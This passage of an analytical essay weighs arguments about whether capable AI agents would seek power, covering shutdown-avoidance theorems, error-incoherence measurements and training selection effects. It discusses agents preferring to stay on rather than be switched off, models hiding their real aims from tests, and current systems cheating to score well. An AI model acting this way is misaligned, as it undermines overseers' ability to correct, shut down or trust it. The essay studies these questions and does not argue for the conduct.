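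This doesn't depend on how strongly the agent prefers one end state to another. Four different values, such as 0, 1, 5 and 20, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders. The highest value falls on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18, whatever the four values are.

Turner and colleagues proved a more general version for Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. If one action's possible futures include a copy of all of another's, plus more, then for any goal, at least half of its reshuffled versions favour the action with more futures. People worry about the case where an agent can be switched off. If switching it off leaves it in one end state, and staying on lets it reach 99 others, then 99% of reshuffled goals favour staying on.

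### Agents that don't choose optimally

No real agent always chooses optimally, but Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022) that the result only requires the agent to be retargetable, which means roughly that changing its goal changes what it does. An agent that picks at random among end states above some minimum value also goes right three times in four.

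An agent that picks one of the four end states at random does too, and so does one that aims for its least favourite. The theorem therefore gives little support to the idea that the tendency grows with intelligence. Looking ahead makes some difference, because an agent that sees only the first fork and tosses a coin will go right only half the time. But once an agent can see past the second fork, planning further ahead makes no difference in this example.

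The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that acts out of habit. The driver who turns left every morning would still turn left at first if given a new destination. Turner has recently argued that instrumental convergence depends on an AI system's psychology, meaning anything that affects how the system chooses its next action.

Turner was answering people who think the danger lies in the tasks themselves. They argue that a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some enormously difficult goal would almost certainly be disastrous for humanity. Turner objects that an AI system doesn't pick plans at random. A system that is averse to lying will look for an honest plan, even if honest plans are less likely to work. Whether a system accepts those lower odds depends on its psychology, although the world determines how much lower they are.

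Studies of winners have a similar problem, because winners are better evidence about which plans work than about which plans capable agents choose. Suppose 500 able people will only use honest plans, which work 5% of the time, and another 500 will use dishonest ones, which work 10% of the time. About 25 honest people and 50 dishonest people will win, so two-thirds of the winners will have cheated, although only half of the able people were willing to.

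Turner's critics can reply that counting possibilities is often a good way to explain an outcome. If two equal containers of gas are connected by an open door, hardly any arrangement of the particles puts more than 55% of them on one side, which explains why someone who shuts the door won't trap that many. A device that tracked every particle could trap that many, but nobody has one. The dispute is then about whether AI training is more like an ordinary door or the device. Developers steer training towards particular behaviour, so I expect it to be less random than the gas, but nobody has shown that they can steer it precisely enough.

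### Objections from Gallow and Thorstad

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent would have desires and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. Even so, Gallow finds much less convergence than Bostrom did.

Part of the disagreement is about the difference between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first, since that would delay the milk. People sometimes reply that such downsides would be tiny for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so people who make this reply are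 assuming they know what the agent wants.

Gallow finds that agents with random desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, or give them more choices later. Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. The three biases may be slight. An agent with ten possible actions is biased towards one of them, in Gallow's sense, if it has an 11% chance of choosing it instead of 10%.

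Having more choices later also doesn't always mean having more power in the ordinary sense. The three end states on the right might be flavours of ice cream, while the one on the left is a large fortune. Going right would still be the better choice for most random desires, because the theorem depends on the number of end states, regardless of how much influence each one brings. Counting every way of spending the fortune as a separate end state would reverse the result.

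David Thorstad, another philosopher, argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems fall well short of showing that AI agents would disempower humanity. One obvious gap is the assumption about goals, since developers don't draw them at random. If training made 90% of agents prefer the left-hand end state, 90% would go left. That wouldn't contradict the theorem, which is about the proportion of possible goals, not the proportion of AI systems that people will build.

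### What data about people can add to a theorem

Chess results can't refute a correct proof, but experiments with people can show whether its assumptions describe real decision-makers. Researchers could build the fork as a computer game and pay 400 people to reach assigned end states, with 100 players assigned to each of the four. If everyone planned correctly, 300 would go right, because three of the end states lie that way. If only 200 went right, many players probably looked no further than the first fork. If 350 did, some must have liked open options for their own sake, like Shin and Ariely's players, who rushed back to save worthless doors.

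Such an experiment would test whether people are retargetable and how far they look ahead. It couldn't show which goals AI systems will have, and the theorem's practical importance depends heavily on that.

### A survey on intelligence and coherence

The last step of the inference assumes that powerful AI systems will pursue goals fairly consistently. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein doubted this and ran a small survey in 2023. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey alongside experiments on AI models. Volunteers listed 60 entities, including animals, well-known people, organisations and machine learning models. Five people ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, or how well their behaviour fits a consistent set of goals. All the raters had a PhD or were working towards one, mostly in neuroscience or machine learning.

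Within each category, the raters judged the smarter entities to be less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that a superintelligence might be a "hot mess" instead of relentlessly pursuing one goal.

But the survey didn't measure who wins. The raters were told to judge capability and, as far as possible, to ignore how effectively an entity uses its intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that smarter entities could be less coherent and still more effective. If effectiveness is capability multiplied by the share of it that serves a goal, an agent with a capability of 100 and a share of 50% scores 50, and would easily beat an agent with a capability of 10 and a share of 90%, which scores 9.

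The raters also disagreed widely about coherence, probably because the question combined several ideas. A thermostat has a simple goal and acts on it consistently, while Google has thousands of projects, some of which conflict. Google was arguably more coherent when it had ten employees, but it is far more powerful now.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tried to replace opinions with measurements. They gave AI models the same question many times and split the error into two parts. Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another:

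error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

For example, suppose the right answer is 10.

| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 or 14, equally often | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 9.9 or 10.1, equally often | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

A model that skilfully pursued the wrong goal should keep making the same mistake, so its error-incoherence should be low. Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

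Errors were less consistent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question also had less consistent errors than shorter ones, so the pattern arises not only because harder questions take longer.

The results for model size were mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, the errors of larger models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as inconsistent as those of smaller models or slightly more so, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error). The researchers infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

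This inconsistency may not be permanent. When the researchers averaged several answers from one model, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance both start at 1, averaging four answers lowers variance to 0.25 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. An agent acting in the world usually can't average four attempts, because it can't undo the first three, but it might check its plans in other ways before acting.

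### What the measure leaves out

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical essay, argues that this isn't what people normally mean by incoherence. The last row of the table illustrates the problem. An almost perfect model gets the highest possible incoherence score, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question gets the lowest. A superintelligence that defeated everyone but made tiny random errors would count as extremely incoherent.

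The essay also accuses the researchers of emphasising the results that suited them. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, larger models had lower error-incoherence on four of five groups of questions. Tests like these also can't rule out that a model is hiding its real aims, because such a model would look friendly and slightly erratic in them.

Hägele and colleagues agreed with some of the criticism. They said the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that they had studied the narrower question of whether a model makes the same errors each time it attempts a task. They also accepted that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. In their current summary, they use the term "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent".

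Another participant in the discussion pointed out that good players often randomise. Ann, in the earlier poker example, bluffs with half of her worthless hands. Researchers who treated only one action as correct would count her variation as error, even though no other strategy would do better against a perfect opponent.

A defender of the paper argued that if AI systems develop powerful general planning before they acquire the right goals, as Yudkowsky expects, they should fail by competently pursuing the wrong goals, so random failures are some evidence against his view. This seems right, but the evidence is weak because the models were mostly answering questions and fixing code, where they had little to gain by pursuing another goal.

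### How people differ from AI systems

People vary much less than AI systems might, since they all have human brains and the same hours in a day. Chess masters look only a ply or two further ahead than club players, and that small difference was no guide to how well programs would play by searching millions of positions. So a weak relationship between planning and winning among people could become much stronger outside the human range. It could also disappear, since a network can play very strong chess without search.

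Laws and social ties also discourage people from acting ruthlessly. A founder who wants a rival's factory has to buy it, and a poker player who cheats may lose friends as well as the right to play. An AI system might care less about prison or friendship, so a ruthless plan that would backfire on a person might work for the system. But developers can monitor an AI system far more closely than a state monitors its citizens, and they can switch it off or retrain it.

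Short lives limit how much it pays to accumulate. Suppose an agent's resources grow by 10% a year, compounded continuously, for as long as it does nothing but gather them. It then stops gathering and works on its goal, at a rate proportional to what it has. If it gathers for *s* years out of a total of *T*, it achieves an amount proportional to

e^(0.1*s*) × (*T* − *s*).

This is largest when the agent leaves itself exactly ten years for the work. An agent with 40 years should therefore spend 30 of them gathering, and one with 200 years should spend 190. An agent with less than ten years should start on its goal at once.

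How much reason an AI agent has to accumulate depends more on the length of time it cares about than on how long it could run. A system that could run for centuries, and cared about that whole period, would have more reason to accumulate than any person. But many AI agents work on tasks that last hours, and an agent that cares only about finishing such a task has less reason than a person does.

Language models also learn from human writing, so if they hoard money or make long plans, they may be imitating people who do. Human behaviour would then carry over to AI systems even if none of those systems had worked out that resources are useful.

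### Selection in training and in contests

Human contests pick winners a few times in a career. Selection happens far more often in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at tasks and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful ones. Small advantages can then have large effects. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts show some habit, and each round of training multiplies the odds of that habit by 1.01. The habit appears in about 2.7% of attempts after 100 rounds and in more than 99% after 1,000. An advantage that small would be nearly impossible to detect in a study of company founders.

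Developers are starting to measure this process. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training method in which each batch reinforces a behaviour in proportion to its current frequency multiplied by its average reward advantage. A behaviour that appears in 10% of attempts is therefore reinforced ten times as strongly as an equally rewarding one that appears in 1%. A long-term plan that the model never tries gets no reinforcement, however good it is. Frequency and advantage together predicted changes in behaviour better than starting frequency alone.

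This kind of training rewards the average result, so it should favour gamblers less than a winner-take-all contest does. The planners in the earlier example had better average scores than the gamblers, so training on the scores would favour planning. But if the reward were a pass for any score above 4, the gamblers would pass nearly 70 times as often as the planners. Developers who set very hard pass-or-fail tasks could therefore recreate the contest's bias towards risk.

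Copies of one AI system can also all fail together. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies an evolutionary model in which every copy faces the same conditions, and a lineage dies out if all its copies choose the wrong action. Suppose one action is right 60% of the time and the other 40%, and copies that choose wrongly leave no successors. A lineage that always chooses the first action will soon die out. Long-run growth is fastest if 60% of the copies choose the first action and 40% choose the second. As with the Kelly rule, selection over many rounds favours avoiding ruin, and it also produces copies that seem inconsistent with one another.

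Selection effects don't disappear in training either. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines traits that spread even though the reward doesn't target them. It tracks them with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's frequency = covariance of the trait with success / average success.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task. It gathers spare resources in four, and three of those succeed. Three of the other six attempts also succeed. The covariance between gathering and success is 0.06 and the average success is 0.6, so if training copies only the successes, the frequency of gathering rises from 40% to 50%. This happens whether gathering caused the successes or merely accompanied them, as cash may accompany success in business. Unlike historians, researchers can rerun the training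 with the resources removed and see whether success falls.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues have gone further with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. This is more direct evidence about powerful agents than any study of champions, because it concerns the process that produces AI systems.

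Reward can also strengthen a habit that only looks like pursuing a goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. If training were more varied and the coin could be anywhere, running right would usually fail, but looking for whatever brings the reward would still work. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests that more diverse training makes a model more likely to reason about how to get reward.

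Human champions seldom get training this varied. Some poker professionals play only one form of the game, which is closer to training with the coin always on the right. AI systems that train on thousands of different tasks may therefore come to rely on general means-end reasoning more than human specialists do. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes something like an early stage of this. Current systems sometimes cheat to score well on tasks, and this misbehaviour, though still somewhat incoherent, increasingly looks like an effort to do well in training and evaluations.

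### The best case on each side

People who expect powerful agents to plan and seek power can argue that human contests understate how much planning helps. Champions differ little in ability, obey laws, have only a human lifespan, and mostly train for one narrow activity. If planning gives even a small advantage under those conditions, it could give a very large one to an AI system that trains on thousands of tasks. Companies also want AI agents that can finish long and difficult projects, which requires them to keep working towards a goal when something goes wrong, even if their behaviour is inconsistent in other ways. Resources and continued operation will also help an agent achieve many of the long-term goals it might have.

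Sceptics can answer that showing why the human evidence might be weak does not show that the claim is true. The theorem assumes that goals are spread evenly over the possibilities, but developers choose an agent's tasks and rewards, and can penalise it for taking more than the task requires. The human evidence also gives sceptics some support, because many of the best competitors rely on learned policies, and the right amount to save or risk depends on what a person wants. An AI system could also be extremely capable by relying on good habits in most situations, without strong goals beyond its task.

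The sceptics' case is weaker for planning than for resource accumulation. Developers reward agents for completing long tasks, which directly encourages planning. Gathering spare resources helps an agent only if the task lasts long enough and nobody penalises it. An agent could therefore become a much better planner than any human champion without accumulating spare resources, as long as its goals end with the task.
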